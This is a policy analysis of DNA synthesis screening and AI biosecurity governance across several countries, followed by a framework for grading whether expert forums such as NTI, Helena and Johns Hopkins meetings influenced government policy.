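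Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene of 900 nucleotides in November 2027. The laboratory must choose a supplier from the public list. The supplier verifies the customer and sends the sequence to a screening service that NIST has verified. The service uses a list of sequences of concern and a method for identifying them, both maintained by NIST. If the service flags the order, federal authorities learn of it even if the supplier later decides the customer is legitimate. The supplier must keep the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years.

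If the laboratory makes the gene on a new benchtop machine instead, the machine must get authorisation from a screening service before it starts. The policy therefore mostly follows the online approach to benchtop screening, but it allows some offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

NTI explains that the government can penalize violations under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, and that an institution could immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a good reason to require approved suppliers for all laboratories, including those with private money, because checking which grant paid for each order would be harder and a mistake could be very expensive.

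The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. The last stage takes effect in October 2027, almost four years after the first executive order and a year after the 2024 framework would have lowered its threshold to 50 nucleotides.

### Who the policy leaves out

A privately funded start-up could order the same 900-nucleotide gene from the same supplier, and the policy would not require anyone to screen the order. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy encourages its use for all orders but includes no way to achieve this.

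An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. The share of the risk outside the policy is probably higher, because that figure covers only legitimate research and someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant to buy DNA.

There is good evidence that voluntary screening is not enough. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening group. The new policy addresses part of this problem, since customer checks should catch an organisation that doesn't exist and NIST will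 run similar tests, but it can't address suppliers that never join the list.

### Reactions to the policy

Specialists mostly welcomed the policy. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers.

Their practical concerns were about staff and money. Esvelt expected a large increase in work for universities' biosafety officers. Endy pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This uncertain funding may be the policy's greatest weakness in the first year, because suppliers cannot qualify until NIST has verified some screening services. A delay at NIST could hold up the whole policy or leave scientists with few places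 to buy DNA.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States. The legal duty is limited to the country, but foreign suppliers will have to meet the same standard to sell to American universities. Hopkins estimates that American buyers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. It also estimates that US requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because a foreign supplier that changed its system for American customers might use it for others too. But that estimate is for rules covering the whole US market, so the November policy should have a smaller effect.

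A future president could also weaken or withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2023 order. Only Congress can make the requirement more permanent and extend it to everyone.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on synthesis security. Hopkins describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

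The bill would also give the White House 90 days for a wider assessment, with the aim of addressing the lack of clear, accountable oversight of biological risks in the United States (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*).

The DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the bill, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory screening would give compliant companies an advantage, because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. A small company that couldn't afford to comply would benefit less, so free screening software matters to the bill's effect on competition.

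House members introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists it as with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills into one that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. Under the combined bill, Commerce would write the rules within a year, and NIST would test the screening services, including against AI-designed sequences.

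A narrower bill has made more progress. H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would support developing best practices and technical standards for screening, but its summary doesn't mention requiring suppliers to screen. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows that the House took it up on 20 July 2026, and BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) lists it as crossing to the Senate the next day. Good standards would make a later mandate easier to enforce and would help NIST with the work that the November policy has since given it.

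All three bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI aims for enactment early in the next Congress, so it evidently does not expect success in the last weeks of this one.

California has had a state law on gene synthesis and its public universities since 2022, before the first federal funding condition. Legislators have since introduced bills to require screening more widely, in New York in January 2025 and in California in February 2026.

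### The June 2026 letter

The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* showed unusually broad support for a federal law. It was published late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN (2026), a biotechnology news outlet. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the head of Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2026), a think tank that helped organise the letter, also lists Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA companies among the signatories.

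They asked Congress to make screening mandatory during its current session and to require suppliers to keep records. They said the requirement should also cover equipment for making DNA. They also said states should consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that suppliers don't face conflicting laws.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the signatories gave the rapid improvement of AI systems as one of their reasons. But the rules they asked for would apply to DNA companies and give AI companies no new duties. An AI executive can easily support a safeguard that another industry has to run, so the DNA makers' signatures are more impressive, despite their commercial interest in a law.

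The November policy met only part of the request. It covers equipment and records, but it is not a law and does not apply to all buyers.

### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

The British government published its screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It covers checks on customers and sequences, how to handle worrying orders, and benchtop machines. It is similar in substance to American guidance from 2023, but compliance is voluntary, and Britain has not tied it to research funding as the United States has. Zakaria and colleagues still described the guidance as voluntary in June 2026.

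Britain may not need a new law to go further. It could make screening a condition of public research grants, as the United States did. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of screening in Britain and the EU which found that the benefits could outweigh the costs, even after allowing for suppliers' and researchers' concerns. These results depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well, but screening is cheap enough that even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could justify it.

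The European Commission proposed a stronger measure on 16 December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU would have to screen orders from every customer and report suspicious transactions. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue.

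If adopted, the EU proposal would cover the private buyers that the American policy leaves out. It would also be harder to reverse, since a later Commission could not withdraw an adopted law by itself. But Hopkins expects adoption only in 2027, and the European Parliament and national governments can change the text before then. Enforcement could also vary among the 27 member states, and a supplier might set up in a country with few inspectors.

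New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill takes a similar approach. It would let the government approve and oversee suppliers, punish those that break the rules, and regulate checks on sequences, customers and benchtop machines. But screening is only a small part of the bill. The rest reforms the country's rules on genetically modified organisms, and Hopkins reports that arguments over those reforms have stalled the bill. A separate bill on screening might have passed more easily, though a small country's parliament may not have found time for one.

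### China and countries without screening rules

China is the largest market without a national policy on synthesis screening. Some of its big suppliers screen anyway, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, which belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they follow its standards. The consortium's members in the 1918 influenza test also had screening commitments, so an attestation does not prove that the checks work.

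Chinese suppliers that want to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need to meet the new US standard. This may bring some of them into a system with outside testing even if Beijing takes no action. But distrust between the two governments makes it hard for companies to share information about suspicious customers, and some American politicians want tighter controls on Chinese suppliers. Hopkins also lists India as a large market without a policy.

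Many other countries are in the same position. Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening in June 2026, according to IBBIS data that Zakaria and colleagues report. This count understates how much DNA is screened, because the consortium's members supply most of the market and some other companies may screen without advertising it. But a malicious buyer might need only one careless supplier. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of the countries had clear rules.

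An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has covered screening since 2024, and any government could write it into law. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that countries without rules begin with basic sequence checks, simple customer checks and good records. They worry that suppliers will give up if governments demand defences against AI-designed sequences from the start. This is sensible, provided governments set a date for the next step, because a country that stopped at basic checks would remain exposed to the designs that most concern the AIxBio forums.

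### Who requires tests of AI models

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. Since August 2025, companies that put the most capable general-purpose AI models on the European market have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the main threshold in the 2023 US order.

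The Act doesn't name specific biological tests. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds some detail. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four kinds of risk that companies must always consider. Companies that sign the code agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test models against that level and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

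The European system leaves the release decision to the company and lets regulators act afterwards, whereas the Johns Hopkins centre recommended a bar on release in 2023. The European approach is faster for companies but gives little protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for biological and chemical risks, sometimes before release. The government set it up without a legal power to demand access to models, so its work depends on companies agreeing to take part. Companies may share more with a technical partner than with a regulator that could fine them, but the arrangement works less well when a company has something to hide.

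The US government also works mainly through voluntary agreements. Companies had to report test results under the 2023 executive order, but that duty ended when the order was revoked. The AI Action Plan tasked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) with evaluating leading models for national security risks, including biological ones, but the plan cannot require companies to submit their models.

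California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including whether a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of those assessments when they release a new model. Developers choose their own tests, so they can comply with weak ones if they describe them honestly. Outsiders can at least see what the tests were, which Pannu and colleagues found impossible for half the developers they examined in 2024.

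Congress has received many other proposals, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, has a 15-page appendix on those about biosecurity and AI. The DNA bills have an easier path than rules for AI models because regulators drafting rules can refer to screening software that suppliers already use and to a monthly NIST test. Specialists still disagree about what would count as a passing result for an AI model.

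### Biological AI tools

Governments have done least about the tools that design proteins and genomes. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, and most of these tools do too narrow a range of tasks to qualify. The 2023 US order set a lower computing threshold for biological models, but the order is no longer in force.

On 28 July 2026, the White House released a policy that restricts some research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces a system based on a list of pathogens with one based on an experiment's possible consequences, which also suits AI-designed agents better.

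The policy calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, Nextgov reports, but monitoring falls far short of managed access. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that federal research policy does not prohibit developing software that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as certain foreign countries. An American university could therefore develop a powerful design tool under this policy, whether or not it checked who downloaded the tool.

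Some US national laboratories already restrict their data and tools, but they do so as owners. A government that wanted to adopt NTI's framework more widely could use the November policy's method by making managed access a condition of research grants for high-risk tools. This would reach many university developers without a new law. It would not reach privately funded companies, and small groups would need help with hosting costs.

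### How the main recommendations stand

The table shows national policy as of late 2026, or the latest date with good evidence. "Required" includes conditions on public funding and requirements still being phased in. "Voluntary" covers guidance and cooperation with government testers. "Proposed" means a bill or draft law, and "absent" means the country has no national policy. "Unclear" means the evidence does not support any of these labels.

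| Recommendation | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | New Zealand | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders and customers | Required for federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027; proposed for everyone else | Voluntary | Proposed | Proposed | Absent; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Screen jobs on benchtop synthesizers | Required for new machines that federally funded buyers purchase | Voluntary | Proposed | Proposed | Absent |
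| Have an outside body check suppliers' screening | Required for suppliers to federally funded buyers | Unclear | Proposed | Proposed | Absent |
| Assess general-purpose AI models for biological risk | Voluntary at federal level; California requires large developers to publish their assessments | Voluntary | Required for the most capable models; the code of practice is voluntary | Unclear | Unclear |
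| Manage access to high-risk biological AI tools | Some national laboratories restrict their own tools; wider policy unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models exclude most of these tools | Unclear | Unclear |

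## Testing whether a forum changed policy

Several governments have adopted measures that the forums recommended, but they might have done so without any forum. A convenor that recommends DNA screening shortly before a government requires it may have persuaded officials, or may have recommended something they were already drafting. These cases are hard to tell apart because convenors invite officials to their meetings and can learn there what a government is planning.

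### Five questions and four grades

Anyone judging a claim of influence can ask:

1. Did the recommendation come first? The date that matters is when officials settled on the policy, which may be long before they published it. NTI released its 2023 report on the day President Biden signed his order on AI, so the published report can't have shaped the order, though earlier conversations might have.
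2. Does the policy share specific content with the recommendation? Many groups have called for DNA screening, so a policy that requires it doesn't point to any one of them. An unusual number or phrase is better evidence.
3. Could the convenor reach the people who wrote the policy? An official's attendance counts for little if that official worked on something else.
4. Do officials or official documents credit the convenor?
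5. Would the policy probably have come anyway?

The answers support one of four grades:

- Shown: the recommendation came first, the policy shares specific content with it, and a document or an official connects the two.
- Plausible: the timing and content fit and there was a channel, but other explanations fit about as well.
- Unsupported: the only evidence is timing, general agreement or the convenor's own word.
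- Ruled out: the policy or the idea came before the forum.

One meeting comes close to the top grade. On 11 January 2010 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, held a meeting about draft guidance that the US health department had published. The draft asked companies to screen orders of double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that participants criticised the 200-base-pair cut-off and suggested having none. They also questioned whether it was enough to screen only for pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. A summary of the meeting went to the department as a formal comment.

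The final guidance dropped the cut-off and recommended screening all double-stranded orders, but kept the narrow list. The department also published its reasons for accepting some comments and rejecting others. Other people had criticised the cut-off too, so the change can't be credited to the meeting alone. But an outsider can follow the argument from the meeting to the comment to the changed text. An outsider can also see that the department refused the other request, though few convenors publish such refusals.

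NTI's influence on the June 2024 statement from the Global Health Security Agenda group also counts as shown, because the statement repeats NTI's wording. The statement is not binding, but that doesn't affect the grade, which measures the strength of the evidence rather than the importance of the policy.

### Helena and the October 2023 order: unsupported

Helena says its statement and the related discussions "have influenced U.S. executive orders on AI", as well as Senate testimony and reports released around Britain's AI summit. Mark Dybul, a doctor and member of Helena, wrote the statement after the Bellagio meeting, with contributions from attendees.

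The meeting probably took place before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Helena's account gives no date for the meeting, but Helena began its six-month review of biological risks in January of that year.

Helena's recommendations match the executive order only in general terms. Helena recommended mandatory screening of DNA orders, while the executive order required it only as a condition of federal funding. Helena also wanted governments to simulate attacks on screening systems to find their weaknesses, and the executive order told the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways of stress-testing them. This is the closest match, but the idea wasn't unique to Helena. The geneticist George Church circulated a proposal in 2004 for screening all DNA orders that already described how to test the system.

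Helena had access to officials. Some people in government contributed to the Bellagio meeting on a not-for-attribution basis, and Helena reports briefing senior members of the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. But it doesn't give dates for the briefings, so they may have come after the order. It also doesn't say whether anyone at Bellagio helped write the order.

As evidence, a later version of Helena's page links to the order, to Senate testimony by Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and to NTI's 2023 report. The link to the order shows only that the order exists. If the testimony or the report drew on Helena's work, then other specialists found that work useful, which is a much smaller achievement than changing a presidential order.

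A federal advisory board had already recommended the order's main measure on DNA, tying research money to the use of suppliers that screen, in December 2006. Hopkins also lists an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the national security adviser and the White House science office to address biosecurity risks from AI. Helena may have been one of many voices that made officials take the subject seriously, but there is no public evidence that it changed any part of the order.

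Helena makes a more careful claim about DEEP VZN, a $125 million US programme to collect and describe unknown animal viruses. It says it raised concerns with officials in 2022 as part of a wider coalition, and that the US aid agency ended the programme in July 2023. Helena names the decision and acknowledges that others were involved, so an outsider could check the claim by asking officials. Its claim about the order would be more convincing if Helena also named a particular provision.

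### The Johns Hopkins meeting: ruled out for the order, unsupported afterwards

The Johns Hopkins meeting took place a month after the order, so it can't have influenced the order, and the host never suggested that it had. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the meeting's takeaways on 19 December 2023.

The meeting could have influenced what came next, but governments have met few of its four requests.

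| Request | Closest government action | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Put pandemic risks first | A 2026 Senate bill would make the Commerce Department pay special attention to DNA sequences that could create pandemic pathogens | Only proposed |
| Bar release of highly capable models until testing is complete | The EU requires companies to assess the most capable models, but companies decide when to release them | In part, for testing |
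| Create a lasting channel for sensitive findings | A US congressional commission proposed a consortium on AI and biology | No public sign of one |
| Set a liability standard with a safe harbour | Proposals only | Not in the United States |

It is hard to credit this meeting with the partial success on testing, because no EU institution attended. In the United States, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their leading models for safety inspections, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Voluntary inspections fall well short of a bar on release. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still asking for mandatory testing before deployment and for liability safe harbours, which is good evidence that the US government had provided neither.

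The request for a channel is the best documented. On 31 January 2024, six weeks after Johns Hopkins published its takeaways, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, proposed a consortium of government, industry and universities. Four organisations, including Johns Hopkins and NTI, responded to the proposal in April. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) described the need for such a body as one of the strongest takeaways from the November meeting.

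The meeting was early enough that it could have inspired the commission's proposal, but their aims don't match well. The commission wanted a consortium to share good practice, find out who was funding research, and improve access to data. Johns Hopkins wanted somewhere to share dangerous test results, and Hopkins and colleagues had to ask the commission to make that kind of sharing a priority. They were sensibly using the meeting's conclusions to try to redirect an existing proposal, which doesn't show that the proposal came from the meeting. The lack of public evidence is not conclusive, though, because a government might keep a channel for secret findings quiet.

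The centre's other work on DNA screening also makes it harder to tell whether the meeting changed policy. Its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page lists recommendations from 2019 and 2022, and Inglesby called for screening requirements in Senate testimony three weeks before the meeting. If one of the centre's ideas about screening was later written into law, its staff might have achieved that without the meeting. A funder deciding whether to pay for another meeting should want evidence of the meeting's own influence, separate from the convenor's.

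### US screening policy: plausible, with strong rivals

NTI, Johns Hopkins and Helena all asked for stronger DNA screening in 2023. The United States issued a framework in 2024 and a replacement in November 2026. Officials attended some of the meetings, but the main features of the 2026 policy have older sources.

| Feature of the November 2026 policy | An earlier source |
|---|---|
| Federal money only for buyers who use suppliers that screen | The federal advisory board in 2006, and a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research organisation, in 2015 |
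| Screening of sequences as short as 50 nucleotides | Comments that the health department requested in 2020, followed by its draft guidance in April 2022 |
| Official standards and simulated attacks | Tasks that the October 2023 order gave to NIST and the Department of Homeland Security |
| Eight years of records | The health department's guidance in 2010 |

This shows that the policy predates the forums of 2023. Sarah Carter was lead author on NTI's 2023 report and had co-written the Venter Institute's report eight years earlier, so NTI was partly bringing an established specialist's ideas to a new audience.

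But the government had known about the funding condition for 17 years before it appeared in a 2023 order about AI, which suggests that concern about AI gave officials a new reason to use it. The forums may have contributed by connecting AI with biological risk, but Eshoo's 2022 letter shows that people in Washington had begun to make that connection before these forums met.

Hopkins and her co-author Ishan Mehta explain the change with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy moves when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. On this view, AI and the Covid-19 pandemic made the problem more visible, decades of work supplied the solution, and both parties cared about national security. Convenors then have the modest and believable role of keeping a well-developed proposal ready until politicians want one. The theory is hard to test, though,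 because it is easy to find all three conditions once a policy has passed.

Company lobbying is another good explanation for the 2026 policy. Epstein and colleagues write that seven DNA companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to reduce misuse and partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong. Companies have a commercial interest in rules that also bind their competitors. That interest explains support for a requirement better than it explains the policy's outside tests, which could embarrass the companies.

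AI companies joined in later. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the June 2026 open letter, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The letter came five months before the new policy. But President Trump had ordered a replacement framework in May 2025, so the letter can't explain why the government decided to write one, and at most it encouraged the White House to finish.

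Congress had its own reasons to act. ARI (2026), which supports the Senate's screening bill, traces the bill's background to an earlier bill by Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, a letter from five Republicans and five Democrats, and both presidents' orders. Convenors may have helped with any of these, but many other people also did the political work.

A change made in 2024 shows that outsiders can affect the details of policy. The draft framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin. After comments from outside government, the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues call this a significant break with a decade of US screening policy. They credit stakeholders' feedback but not any particular forum. If a convenor had asked for this change, it could publish its comment beside the draft and final versions to make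 a strong case that it had influenced the policy.

Two state bills show that good advice is not enough to change policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins testified for a Maryland screening bill in 2021 and a California one in 2022. Maryland's sponsors withdrew their bill after an industry group objected to a patchwork of state laws, while California's passed. Gronvall supported both, so her testimony can't explain the difference. California's bill may have been easier to accept because it asked for less. It dealt with what public universities buy, whereas Maryland's would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day.

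It is plausible that the forums helped keep screening on the agenda and made it part of the debate about AI. A version of the policy would probably have come without them, perhaps later.

### The UK screening guidance: unsupported for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank, so it could plausibly have influenced the UK's screening guidance of October 2024. One of its staff, Sophie Rose, attended the Johns Hopkins meeting, and four officials from the UK Cabinet Office joined by video.

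But the presence of Rose and these officials at a US meeting about AI is only weak evidence that her organisation shaped the guidance on DNA screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the officials as responsible for carrying out recommendations from Britain's AI taskforce, while the guidance came from a different department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The meeting mainly discussed general-purpose AI models, and Rose and the officials may well have known each other already.

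The American guidance is a better explanation. Hopkins and Mehta point to informal networks among officials and to Britain's habit of following US approaches to technology. The two governments also had a formal channel. In January 2024 the Cabinet Office and the White House National Security Council announced a regular dialogue on biological security, whose aims included shaping global standards, according to the Pandora Report (2024), a biosecurity newsletter. The British guidance appeared nine months later.

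Among nonprofits, IBBIS has better evidence of access. NTI reports that Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy named IBBIS among the private and non-governmental bodies the government would work closely with. Unusually, this was before NTI launched IBBIS in February 2024. The mention shows that officials took the project seriously, but not that IBBIS wrote any of the guidance.

The best place to look for British influence is where the guidance differs from the American version. For example, suppliers must ask repeat customers to update their information every 18 months, and users must assess the risks of any synthetic sequence that could count as a "harmful substance" under British law. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had proposed the 18-month interval before the government did, its claim of influence would be much stronger. Without something that specific, we have evidence only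 that the Centre worked on the same subject in the same country, though it may still have given useful advice in private.

### People who carry ideas between posts

Policies and reports rarely record where an idea came from, but lists of participants show where people went.

| Person | Post at the Johns Hopkins meeting in 2023 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Shankar Sundaram | White House National Security Council | Contributing author and core adviser for Harvard's 2026 report, *Deterrence by Resilience* |
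| Ben Buchanan | White House National Security Council | Advised on the same report |
| Gerald Epstein | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | RAND, where he co-wrote the 2026 history of US screening policy |
| Anjali Gopal | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Anthropic |

The Harvard report repeats the meeting's requests for testing and a liability safe harbour. Sundaram may have brought ideas from the meeting, but his name on both lists doesn't prove it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues credit him with writing about a national facility for biological data, which was not one of the meeting's four requests. Many people had also discussed testing and liability by 2026, and the report had other advisers from this field, including Ernest Moniz of NTI.

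An official at a forum may also suggest a policy that the convenor then publishes as its own conclusion. If the government later adopts the policy, the convenor appears to have influenced the official, even though the idea came from the official. Rules against attribution make this almost impossible for outsiders to detect.

Epstein co-wrote a 2007 report that set out options such as requiring companies to use approved screening software, then attended the 2023 meeting as a member of the host's staff. Some of the ideas he discussed there were 16 years older than the forum. His knowledge makes him an excellent historian of the policy, but he is also writing about work he took part in.

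### Who writes the record

Convenors write most of the accounts of their own influence, and they have good reason to report successes because donors want to know what their money achieved. Few people ask them which recommendations governments ignored. Readers therefore see the cases in which a policy followed a meeting, but not the many in which none did.

The two histories of US screening policy also come from insiders. Hopkins, like Epstein, attended the 2023 meeting as a member of the host's staff. Both histories give most of the credit to advisory boards, companies, officials and Congress rather than to the centre, which makes them more believable.

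Funding is a harder problem because one organisation can support several parts of the same campaign. Sentinel Bio, a US nonprofit funder, paid for NTI's framework on managed access, has a representative on NTI's Forum, and takes a public position on DNA screening. In June 2026 it published a DNA security strategy on the website of the Institute for Progress, one of the two organisers of that month's open letter. On 5 November, the day the White House released its screening policy, Tessa Alexanian joined Sentinel Bio to run its DNA security programme. She had helped build the screening software that IBBIS distributes.

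None of this is improper, and a funder with a clear goal should support people who can achieve it. But, as with the proposals on managed access, a minister should not count agreement among a forum, a think tank, a software developer and a funder as four independent views. Inglesby, who hosted the Johns Hopkins meeting, is also on FAI's list of signatories to the open letter. Organisations that campaign together should disclose shared funders and staff so readers can judge how independent their support is.

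Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio thanked "champions inside and outside of government" for the November policy without naming them. This is some evidence that outsiders helped, but Sentinel Bio supported the campaign. An official's account of which advice changed the draft would be more useful. Researchers could also read the public comments that the health department received in 2020 and 2022 and check which requests appeared in the next version. This would take time, but it would cover the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded.

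### Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio has also published a better test of its own work. It wants to meet four targets by 2030:

- Coverage. More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- Uncertainty for attackers. A malicious buyer can't easily tell which companies might let an order through.
- Access. Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
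- Effectiveness. In realistic simulated attacks, 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.

These are better measures than how often governments or other nonprofits cite a forum. Allied organisations can raise their citation counts by quoting one another, even if no company changes how it handles an order. The targets depend mostly on what companies do, so it would be clear if Sentinel Bio missed them.

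Counting recommendations can overstate progress. Helena, INHR and others have recommended screening on benchtop synthesizers, but Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines.

The 69 suppliers that Zakaria and colleagues report as having publicly identifiable screening are about 10% of the 700 or more known worldwide. To meet the target, about 560 of 700 would have to screen. Because the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the rest, it would also be useful to measure the share of orders screened.

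The effectiveness target presumably applies only to companies that screen, because 90% of all suppliers couldn't pass if only 80% were screening. On that reading, Sentinel Bio could barely meet both targets if 72% of suppliers were able to catch a dangerous order, leaving almost 200 of the 700 that could not. The target on uncertainty matters because an attacker who knew which 200 they were could order from one of them.

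People also need to agree on what counts as a realistic test. After most suppliers in a test shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, the industry consortium called the result misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it said the companies knew the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, some of the companies may have trusted a reputable customer. An outside body should set the rules before the next test, and someone other than Sentinel Bio should report the results.

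The targets may become outdated. Monrad and colleagues warn that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA, and more capable AI agents, could make screening less reliable. They say they would then give screening a lower priority, even though they have long supported it. This is a good commitment for a funder to make, and it would be stronger if they said what result would change their minds.

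Meeting all four targets would not show who deserves the credit, but comparing groups of suppliers would help. Once the US policy takes full effect in October 2027, suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories will have to screen, while many others will not. If screening increases only in the first group, the US requirement is the likely cause. The convenors will have a much better claim to credit if screening also increases among suppliers with no American customers and no legal duty to screen, especially those that adopted IBBIS's free software.
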